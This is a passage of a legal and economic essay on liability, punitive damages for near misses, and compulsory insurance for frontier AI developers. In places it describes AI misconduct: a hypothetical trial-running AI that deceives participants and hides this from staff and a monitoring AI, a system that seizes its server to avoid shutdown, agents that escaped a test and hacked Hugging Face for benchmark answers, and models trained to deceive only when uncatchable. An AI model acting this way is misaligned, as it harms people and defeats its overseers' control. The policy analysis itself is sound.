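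His other example favours negligence over strict liability. A developer can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. One would put $1 trillion of property at risk and the other $5 trillion, but the second is more profitable. The developer has less than $1 trillion, say $800 billion. Under strict liability it expects to lose $8 billion either way, so it takes the more profitable option, although this adds $40 billion to society's expected loss.

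Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might help persuade a jury that the developer was careful. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the developer's chance of escaping liability would be worth $800 million, which is a serious reason to give up some profit. For the developer with $5 billion, the same increase would be worth about $5 million. Negligence therefore helps most when a company is very rich but still could not pay for all the harm.

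It does so at the victims' expense. If the developer with $5 billion met the standard of care and the disaster happened anyway, the victims would get nothing, whereas under strict liability they would get 2.5 cents for each dollar of harm.

Ramakrishnan also thinks a negligence rule gives lawyers more influence inside the company. Under that rule, a general counsel can tell executives that following best practice might save the firm from bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says the counsel could not make this argument under strict liability. That claim seems too strong, because best practice would still make the disaster less likely. But the lawyer's case would be weaker, and more decisions might fall to programmers and businesspeople who worry less about legal risk.

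### What developers could pay in late 2026

The leading developers have much more to lose than $5 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at its November listing, and OpenAI's latest target for its private valuation at $1.25 trillion. Even if Anthropic had kept all the proceeds, including those from shares that existing shareholders planned to sell, it would have had only about $250 billion in cash.

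The table compares these sums with several possible harms. Friedman gives the figures for Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic as a guide to what an AI disaster might cost.

| Harm | Size | Share that $250 billion in cash would cover | Share that $1.5 trillion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | All | All |
| Ramakrishnan's first example | $200 billion | All | All |
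| Second example, safer release | $1 trillion | 25% | All |
| Second example, riskier release | $5 trillion | 5% | 30% |
| A million deaths | $10 trillion | 2.5% | 15% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US cost | $16 trillion | 1.6% | 9% |

Cash is the better guide to what victims would receive, but how much the owners could lose depends more on the company's value. By either measure, Anthropic has enough at stake to choose the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's first example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, roughly what insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic could pay that amount several times over.

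In the second example, strict liability would give a $1.5 trillion company some reason to choose the safer release. It would expect to lose $10 billion with the safer release and $15 billion with the riskier one. But the $5 billion difference is only an eighth of the extra harm to society, so the company would still choose the riskier release if doing so brought in another $6 billion.

A high valuation also doesn't guarantee that a developer could pay victims. Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 to above $110 in the week to 1 December, adding about $500 billion to its value, and they could fall faster after a disaster. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related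 incident'* that the company has told investors its insurance policies may be insufficient.

### Gambling when ruin is close

A company that expects to go bankrupt has a reason to take risks that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a developer with $5 billion owes $6 billion for an earlier accident, due next year. If it does nothing, the victims take the $5 billion and the shareholders get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model with a 20 per cent chance of earning $10 billion and an 80 per cent chance of losing everything.

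On average this gamble loses $2 billion, even before counting any harm the new model does. The shareholders should still want it, because it gives them a 20 per cent chance of keeping $9 billion and they would otherwise get nothing. They gamble at the earlier victims' expense, as the amount those victims can expect to recover falls from $5 billion to $1.2 billion. A bank that lends to a developer can write limits on such risks into the loan, but accident victims never had a chance to negotiate any.

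Heavy liability can therefore make a developer more reckless if it brings the company close to ruin without closing it or changing who controls it. Any scheme of very large awards, including punitive damages for near misses, carries this risk.

Competition can have a similar effect on a company that is far from bankruptcy. Friedman argues that the rewards for being first push developers to neglect safety. He quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying he held back on humanoid robots until he realised others would build them anyway. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

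Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion. Six months of extra testing would cut the chance of a disaster that ruins it by one percentage point, but would let a rival take a tenth of its value. The testing would save the owners $15 billion on average and cost them $150 billion, so they would skip it. Much of that $150 billion would go to the rival, so it would not be a loss to society. Making the company richer would not solve the problem, because its owners would then lose more from falling behind as well as from ruin.

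### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that other frontier developers pay whatever damages the responsible developer cannot. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would set each company's share. He takes the idea from state funds that require other insurers to contribute when one fails.

In Ramakrishnan's first example, the rivals would owe up to $195 billion. They would expect to pay $1.95 billion if the developer used the basic regime and $195 million if it used the comprehensive one. The comprehensive regime would cost the developer an extra $145 million, which the rivals could cover and still save about $1.6 billion.

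The developer's own incentive would not change, because it would still lose only its $5 billion. The proposal therefore depends on whether rivals could inspect the developer's work and make a deal with it. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and shared safety tools, and he would exempt these agreements from antitrust law if necessary. But the companies have valuable secrets to keep from one another, and a foreign developer might refuse to take part.

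Policymakers must also decide when rivals should start paying. If rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, that company can't rely on them to rescue it. Friedman worries that if it then went bankrupt, its staff and technology could end up with less scrupulous owners.

### Making executives and directors pay

Writers on AI liability have said little about making the people who run a developer pay, but plaintiffs have started to blame individuals. Ramakrishnan describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved a launch forward to beat Google by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. The plaintiffs would have to prove these claims.

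US law generally makes executives liable for torts they personally commit or direct, but not simply for running a company that commits one. A legislature could also make them pay when the company cannot. Suppose the chief executive in Ramakrishnan's first example owns 2 per cent of the developer and has $1 billion of other wealth.

| Safety regime | Executive's expected loss through shares | Expected loss of other wealth | Total |
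|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1.2 million | $10 million | $11.2 million |
| Advanced | $1.5 million | $5 million | $6.5 million |
| Comprehensive | $4.1 million | $1 million | $5.1 million |

The executive prefers the basic regime without personal liability, like any other shareholder, but prefers the comprehensive regime with it. The $1 billion would hardly help the victims, since it is half a per cent of the harm. It changes the decision because the executive bears all of the personal liability but only a fiftieth of the cost of safety. An executive with $100 million of other wealth would choose only the advanced regime.

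The same imbalance could make executives too cautious. Suppose a release would earn the company $300 million and had a 1 per cent chance of doing $4 billion of harm. The release would be worthwhile because the expected harm is only $40 million. But if the executive were personally liable for all of the harm, they would expect to lose $10 million and gain at most $6 million through shares. This problem would be smaller if personal liability applied only to harm that the company could not pay for, or only to reckless decisions.

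Insurance could also weaken executives' personal liability. Companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal bills and buy insurance for them. A promise from a bankrupt company is worth little, but an insurer could still pay. Unless the law limited such cover, the executive might have much less than $1 billion at risk. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this kind of insurance.

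Executives might respond by avoiding written warnings, just as Ramakrishnan fears that companies will avoid investigating risks. The job might also attract people who think a disaster is almost impossible and so would not worry much about losing their savings.

Directors may have reasons other than money to prevent a catastrophe. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Such directors could consider harms far larger than the company could pay for. But under Delaware law, only stockholders, not injured outsiders, can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

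Executives can run out of money too. If a $1 trillion disaster would already ruin them, strict personal liability gives them no further reason to avoid a $5 trillion one. In Ramakrishnan's second example, personal liability would give them a reason to choose the safer release only if that choice improved their chance of escaping liability, as it might under a negligence rule.

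## Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would ruin a developer, its rivals and its executives and still leave most of the harm uncompensated. In January 2024, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposed collecting damages before such a disaster happens. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for but that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for having taken that risk.

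His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some, and hides this from the staff and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. A system with more ambitious goals might have concealed its behaviour until it could do far more damage, and the developer probably could not have been confident beforehand that this one would do only limited harm.

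In Lawfare, Weil imagines a case in which 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

### The formula

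Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that each plaintiff receives:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

- *N* is the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate, judged when the developer trained or released the system.
- *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
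- *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm to expect from the developer's conduct.
- *E*<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the risk.
- *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion and each participant suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm. If the elasticities are all equal, *S* is $20 million.

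The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk. It is 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. Suppose half the participants fell ill because the system deceived them, and the other half because it made an ordinary mistake in calculating doses. If the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the mistake, the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would then receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million, leaving the total at $2 billion.

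The proposal needs a threshold above which harms count as too large to compensate. Weil set it at $1 trillion in his paper. On AXRP, he said he would start lower and let a developer raise the threshold by showing that it could buy more insurance, such as a $100 billion policy. Like Hanson, he would not give all of the extra damages to the plaintiffs. Part would go to an AI safety fund.

### $80 billion or $800 billion

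In Weil's earlier example, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction came to an expected loss of $80 billion. If the developer is sure to have one near miss before any catastrophe, an $80 billion award makes it pay for the whole risk. If only one such project in ten produces a near miss, the developers of the other nine pay nothing, so the award has to be $800 billion.

Weil's post is inconsistent about which of these a court should award. Suppose the near miss does $10 million of harm and had a 10 per cent chance of happening. Weil defines *C*<sub>T</sub> as expected harm, which is $1 million here, so the formula multiplies *N* by ten and gives $800 billion. But when he explains how to estimate *C*<sub>T</sub>, he uses the harm the system has done, because he presumes its developer will withdraw it. That makes *C*<sub>T</sub> $10 million and the award $80 billion. A developer with a 10 per cent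 chance of paying $80 billion expects to pay $8 billion, a tenth of the harm it should expect to cause. Weil's definition therefore serves his purpose better than his way of estimating *C*<sub>T</sub> does.

The next table uses the definition to compare a developer that can lose $250 billion, the upper estimate of Anthropic's cash, with one that can lose $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's approximate value.

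| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Expected payment with $250 billion to lose | Expected payment with $1.5 trillion to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $25 billion | $80 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $2.5 billion | $15 billion |

So the judgment-proof problem returns when near misses are rare or the danger is great. Even if a near miss were certain, a company with $1.5 trillion to lose could pay the full award only if the extinction risk were below about one in 53,000. Weil accepts that at some level of risk the award becomes too big to collect. Certain ruin would still be a strong reason for caution, but a risk of one in 1,000 would cost the company no more than a risk of one in 50,000. Many of those most worried about AI put the danger well above one in 1,000.

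### Do warnings come first?

Weil's proposal can work with few near misses, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system will probably cause one before it causes a catastrophe. If the law were clear enough, developers might work so hard to avoid near misses that no court ever had to award punitive damages. Filan, the AXRP host, thought ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims never sue and juries vary.

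A misaligned system might reveal itself early because its goals are narrow. The trial system, for example, might have no reason to avoid getting caught once it had its results. A system may also try something ambitious and fail. Weil imagines one that scams people online to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before anyone manages to shut it down.

Filan worried that very capable systems would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even if one system gave no warning, a very similar one probably would, so developers would still have a reason to guard against such failures. But he admitted that he doesn't know how often warnings will come, and said that dangers without them would need other policies. Trout likewise thinks that compensable harms that accompany uninsurable risks may be hard to find.

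Filan's worry seems the more serious for future systems. The abilities that would let a system cause a catastrophe, such as planning and deception, would also help it avoid small, visible failures. As systems improve, *N* could therefore rise while the chance of a near miss falls, and both changes would push the necessary award beyond what a developer can pay.

Punitive damages for a near miss also require an injured person who can sue. A developer that catches a dangerous system in the laboratory before it harms anyone therefore owes nothing. That is the right result if good monitoring stopped the system, but not if the developer was lucky.

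### Removing the warning but not the danger

A developer might train a model against every small deception its testers find, until the model deceives people only when nobody can catch it. That would stop the near misses without removing the danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) agreed that liability could have this effect, in reply to a reader's comment on his summary of the paper. He therefore wants the formula to weight elasticity heavily, so that developers owe large punitive damages only for injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

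The formula as he posted it doesn't quite do this. It divides each plaintiff's elasticity by the average, so it determines how the plaintiffs share the award but not its size. If every compensable harm has an elasticity of 0.2, the ratio is 1 and the developer owes the full *N*. It could avoid the whole award by fixing a fault that has little to do with the catastrophe. A court could instead multiply by *E*<sub>P</sub> alone, which here would cut the award to a fifth of *N*. The developer would have less reason to concentrate on the wrong fault, but it would also pay for much less of the danger.

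Weil has another defence, based on *C*<sub>T</sub>. If a developer makes near misses rarer without reducing the danger, each remaining near miss leads to a larger award. Cutting the chance of a near miss from 100 to 10 per cent raises the award from $80 billion to $800 billion, so the expected bill stays at $80 billion. According to Weil, the developer would gain on punitive damages only if it eliminated compensable harm altogether.

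This defence fails if courts base *C*<sub>T</sub> on the harm that actually happened, because the award then stays at $80 billion however rare near misses become. It also fails for a developer that cannot pay. With $250 billion to lose, the developer in the table reduces its expected payment from $80 billion to $25 billion without reducing the danger to the world.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

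Weil would have experts estimate *N* from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it, and another to estimate the chance that a capable model would do so. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum, since the tests will miss some routes. Experts could also look at signs such as a tendency to seek power or resist shutdown.

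Suppose one expert estimates a 1 per cent chance that a system is capable of causing human extinction, and a 0.01 per cent chance that it would do so if it were capable. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and an award of $80 billion. Another expert's estimates of 3 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which also sound small, give an award of $2.4 trillion.

The jury must also avoid hindsight. *N* is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, with the information the developer had or should have had. Weil's post therefore lets evaluators use the accident to choose which routes to study, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those routes were. This removes part of the advantage he claims juries have over regulators, which is that they have seen how the system failed. He was less strict on AXRP, where he said the manner of failure can help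 show what the developer should have known, as long as jurors don't read too much into it.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised, to vary widely, and to leave out much of the available information. He thinks developers might consider powerful legal teams a safer investment than safety. Weil answers that only the average award matters, but this doesn't hold when awards can exceed what a developer has to lose. If half of all juries awarded nothing after a near miss and half awarded $800 billion, the average award would be $400 billion. A developer with $250 billion to lose could pay no more than that, so it would expect to pay only $125 billion on average. It would also be very hard to check whether juries were right on average, because harms with a one-in-a-million chance almost never happen.

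### Malice or recklessness

US courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which Weil describes as well beyond ordinary carelessness. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes a recent case in which a California jury awarded punitive damages against Meta after seeing evidence of what the company knew and how it had deliberately designed its platforms. The clinical-trial developer may have believed its system was safe, so under present law its victims would probably get only compensation.

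Weil replies that the requirement makes little sense if punitive damages are meant to deter. Ordinary damages can be too low to deter a company that meant no harm, for instance because most victims never sue. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up the shortfall. Weil extends their reasoning to injuries that could have happened but didn't. Courts haven't adopted even Shavell and Polinsky's version, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his.

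People who think punitive damages should express society's disapproval have a reason to keep the requirement. Weil points out that criminal law already punishes attempted murder more heavily than assault, even when the victim's injuries are the same. But the attempt is worse because of the intent to kill, so the comparison fits a malicious developer much better than a careful one.

A legislature could remove the requirement for AI alone. Weil thinks courts could not make such a narrow exception and would have to change the rule for every kind of accident. He admits that statutes on tort liability almost always make it harder to sue. But he hopes that if legislators ever seriously consider banning or pausing large training runs, making companies pay for their risks will look moderate.

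### What the Supreme Court allows

The US Supreme Court has held that the constitutional right to due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be acceptable. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. A limit of 9 to 1 would reduce the punitive damages from $2 billion to $90 million. A near miss would itself have to cause nearly $9 billion of harm to support an award of $80 billion under that limit.

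Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. One is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. He also thinks a statute would address much of the Court's concern about fairness, because developers would know in advance what they might owe. Trout still thinks the proposal may violate due process.

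The limit on punishing harm to outsiders may be harder to overcome. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, though jurors may consider the risk to others in deciding how blameworthy the conduct was. The Court also explained that the potential harm it had counted in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff.

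Nearly all of *N* is potential harm to other people. In the extinction example, a plaintiff's own share of the $80 billion is $10, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death multiplied by a $10 million value of life. Advance notice doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can know what it will owe and still be paying for harm to strangers. Weil's broader argument that punitive damages exist to deter is more useful here. A plaintiff's lawyer could say that the strangers have not yet been injured, so the award charges the developer for creating a risk rather than punishing it for harming them. Whether the Court would accept that distinction is hard to predict. A legislature might avoid the question by making the payment a civil penalty owed to the state, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines could then apply, and the scheme would look more like regulation.

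Another problem is that almost every state bars a family from suing for what life was worth to the relative who died. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would reach that result, and he wants legislatures to change the rule.

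### Was the Hugging Face attack a near miss?

The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Weil (2026) wrote in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the breach revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, the same failures "that the gravest scenarios would run through". If so, better containment would have reduced the risk of both the breach and those scenarios, and the elasticity would be high.

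The attack also supports Weil's expectation of warnings, at least for current systems. But Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The attack was fairly clumsy, so a developer that slow to notice it might never notice a more careful attack.

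The amount of compensable harm is less clear. Porcaro calls the data loss known by late July fairly benign, because the agents took the answers to a benchmark. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face demanded $100 million from OpenAI, but the demand is not proof of loss. If its losses were purely financial, a negligence claim might fail before any court considered punitive damages.

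OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers had a narrow goal and were never likely to cause a catastrophe. Weil has conceded that a developer might owe little for a near miss if it could show that it had been very confident beforehand that a catastrophe was unlikely, though he doubts that many could. OpenAI could also blame an engineer's mistake in setting up the test. That would make the agents seem less alarming but might not reduce the award much, because the same mistake could let out a more dangerous system.

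The award would depend mostly on the probability the jury chose. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would add $80 billion, 800 times what Hugging Face demanded. A one-in-a-billion risk would add $80 million, less than the demand. Jurors would have little evidence for choosing between those probabilities. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, but under current law any plaintiff seeking punitive damages in tort would first have to show malice or recklessness, which would be easier after a second such escape than after the first.

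## Compulsory liability insurance

The effect of punitive damages for a near miss still depends on how much the developer has to lose. Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money to what the developer can pay in claims, as it does for drivers. It would also turn part of an uncertain future cost into an annual premium, which the developer pays whether or not an accident happens.

Supporters want compulsory insurance to make more money available to compensate a developer's victims. They also want it to give insurers a reason to inspect developers, charge more for riskier conduct, and refuse cover to companies that won't take basic precautions.

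### What the insurer has to see

Insurance can also make a company less careful. In the hospital example, a strictly liable developer without insurance buys the $300,000 containment system because it cuts expected damages from $1 million to $200,000 a year.

Suppose an insurer covers the whole loss. If the insurer can see whether the system is in place, it can lower the premium from $1 million to $200,000 (ignoring its own costs), and the developer will still buy the system. If it charges the same premium either way, the developer saves $300,000 by leaving the system out. Economists call this reduced care "moral hazard". A mandate makes people safer only if the insurer's inspections and prices more than offset this effect.

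For larger harms, the amount of cover matters too. Ramakrishnan's developer had $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion disaster. The table shows, in millions of dollars, its total expected spending on safety, accurately priced insurance and its own losses.

| Cover required | Basic safety | Advanced safety | Comprehensive safety | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
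| $2 billion | 80 | 85 | 207 | Basic |
| $20 billion | 260 | 175 | 225 | Advanced |
| $35 billion | 410 | 250 | 240 | Comprehensive |

Only the last row gives the best result for society, because it is the only one where the cover and the developer's own assets together exceed the $37.5 billion the developer needs to have at stake. But that row requires more cover than the roughly $20 billion insurers could feasibly provide.

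### Weil's mandate

Weil's mandate would require more insurance or capital as a model's dangerous capabilities grew. For example, a regulator might require $50 million for a model that can find flaws only in simple code, and $20 billion for one that can attack a power grid by itself.

Under this rule, a developer would save money if its model scored poorly on a test of dangerous capabilities, so someone other than the developer would have to run the tests. The rule also wouldn't cover a model that escaped during testing before its release, unless the duty to insure had already begun.

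Insurance cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold made this point to a California working group whose draft report implied that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company that never expects to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it, and if the state makes it buy a policy anyway, the premium won't reflect the risk. The pharmacy that lost three days' trade because of the hospital break-in probably cannot sue, so an insurer would expect to pay nothing for such losses and would offer no discount for preventing them. Insurers would do the same wherever a safe harbour or federal preemption removed liability.

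### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after insurers would not cover the nuclear power plants that US companies were first considering building. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar law for frontier AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or the target, such as a power grid.

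Liability for these events would be strict. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not the businesses that used its model. This would keep several insurers from having to set aside money for the same accident. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped so that insurers knew the most they could owe.

Trout responds to Weil's objection to caps by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a legal cap well above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them do less.

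This answer is weaker now that some developers are so rich. A $200 billion cap on liability would protect most of the owners' stake in a $1.5 trillion company such as Anthropic. It would also make liability the same for a release that might do $1 trillion of harm as for one that might do $5 trillion.

### How Price-Anderson divides the bill

The Act spreads the cost of an accident over several layers. The amounts below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

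| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress votes for relief | Not fixed |

The main figures were still in force in August 2026, according to *Title 10* of the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year for any one accident, so collecting the whole layer would take more than six years.

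If an accident caused $20 billion of harm, the layers would cover about $16.3 billion. Victims would bear the remaining $3.7 billion unless Congress helped them, and the Act requires Congress only to decide whether more relief is needed. If the accident caused $200 billion of harm, the layers would cover about 8 per cent.

The only serious test of the US nuclear insurance scheme so far was a small one, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, roughly half of the first layer of coverage at the time, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

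### Did insurers make reactors safer?

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives nuclear insurers some of the credit for a fall of more than 90 per cent in critical safety incidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for those it rates as riskier. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years, but the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right.

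That is impressive evidence that insurers can price a rare risk from few past accidents. But nuclear plants also need a federal licence, which the regulator can suspend if the owner lacks financial cover, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurers. Nuclear power is therefore a precedent for adding insurance to strong regulation rather than replacing regulation with insurance.

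The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that required for nuclear plants. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that a reactor accident happens at one known place, while a defect in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. It might be hard even to agree that a single event had occurred.

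The nuclear pool also spreads its second layer across 95 reactors. If only five frontier developers joined an AI pool, each would have to promise $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion. The leading developers could afford this, but a newcomer probably could not.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurance against cyberattacks is a better guide to what would happen with AI. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand that market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from customers' claims which defences worked and reward customers for using them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the insurance did little to strengthen security.

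Cyber insurers had too little information about losses. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also relied on questionnaires more than on inspection. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it has forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Because insurers could not measure such differences, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security usually saved nothing.

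Competition made thorough inspection even harder. Schwarcz and Wolff's later article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), explains that brokers and customers pressed for quick, undemanding assessments, and insurers feared losing business to rivals that asked for less. After an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been missing, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. Leaving out this information reduced the customer's liability but kept insurers from learning which safeguards worked.

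The largest losses were also correlated. A flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit customers in every country and industry on the same day, so insurers limited how much cover they sold and excluded some catastrophes. The same could happen with AI, because many businesses depend on the same few models.

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to study. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests. They admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems as insurers.

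### Trout's reply

Trout answers that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some precautions that every customer must take. AI may be easier to inspect than a nuclear reactor was in the 1950s, because testers can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails.

He also thinks crude premiums can help. If an insurer charges by the number of agents a developer runs, doubling the number roughly doubles the premium, which discourages reckless expansion. But like the flat tax on copies of an agent, such a premium gives the developer no reason to make each agent safer.

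In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, Trout adds that cyber insurers have stayed profitable through large attacks. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, they lost only 32.4 per cent of their premium income to claims. That is good evidence that insurers can estimate their total losses, but Schwarcz and Wolff already accept that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent. They doubt only that it makes customers safer, which the 2017 figure does not measure.

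Studies of pollution insurance are more relevant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against rare, severe accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. These findings support requiring insurance only for catastrophes. However, nobody knows how to tell whether a frontier model is safe, as an inspector can with a storage tank.

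### When insurers reduce harm

The same article sets out the conditions under which insurers are likely to reduce harm. The table applies the main ones to frontier AI as of late 2026.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Companies have too little reason to take care | Yes. They are racing for customers, and rivals share the benefit of their safety research |
| Insurers have a few large customers, each worth inspecting | Yes |
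| Insurers stand to lose a lot in a catastrophe | No. Policies are small and exclude many catastrophes |
| Liability is clear and strict | Mostly no. Negligence is still the main rule |
| The law and the technology change slowly | No |
| A specialist insurer dominates the market | No |
| Insurers know which disasters to look for | Partly |

A dominant insurer can help because competition discourages insurers from spending on safety. If one insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a rival that didn't pay for it can offer those customers a lower premium.

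Under negligence, however, a dominant insurer might prefer low safety standards. Because courts look to industry practice, research that raised the standard could expose the insurer's other customers to lawsuits. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability, because there is then less to gain from hiring lawyers instead of preventing harm. This supports Weil against Ramakrishnan, but only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Insurers withdrew from much of the US liability market in the 1970s and 1980s, and one lesson Trout draws is that the supply of insurance depends on stable law. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, likewise argues that the standard case for strict liability relies on companies' insurance without considering the effects of expanding liability.

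### A shallow mandate and a deep one

Trout expects little from a mandate that makes many companies buy about $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete to sell this cover, wait to see what claims came in, and do little to prevent them.

He would instead require only the few frontier developers to insure, each for at least about $2 billion, against named catastrophes that the policy could not exclude. They would have to use a financially strong outside insurer. They could not use a captive, which is an insurance company that a developer owns and that covers only that developer, because it would not challenge its owner's judgement. Weil's plan is looser because it accepts capital in place of a policy. The nuclear regulations also let an owner prove that it has adequate resources of its own instead.

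Even $2 billion is small compared with the harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, moving from basic to advanced safety would save an insurer with $2 billion at stake an average of $10 million a year, but would cost the developer an extra $40 million. The insurer could not afford a discount large enough to persuade the developer to make the change, so it would have to refuse cover until the developer did.

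Trout would prefer that insurer to be a mutual owned by the developers, who could lend it engineers and share the cost of safety research. But saving $10 million in claims would not justify spending $40 million for a mutual either. Its owners would need another reason to spend that much, such as preventing one company's disaster from damaging the whole industry's reputation. If developers did not form a mutual, Trout would have the government require insurers to create a joint pool.

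Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance. He says that he finished this research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

### The insurance market in 2026

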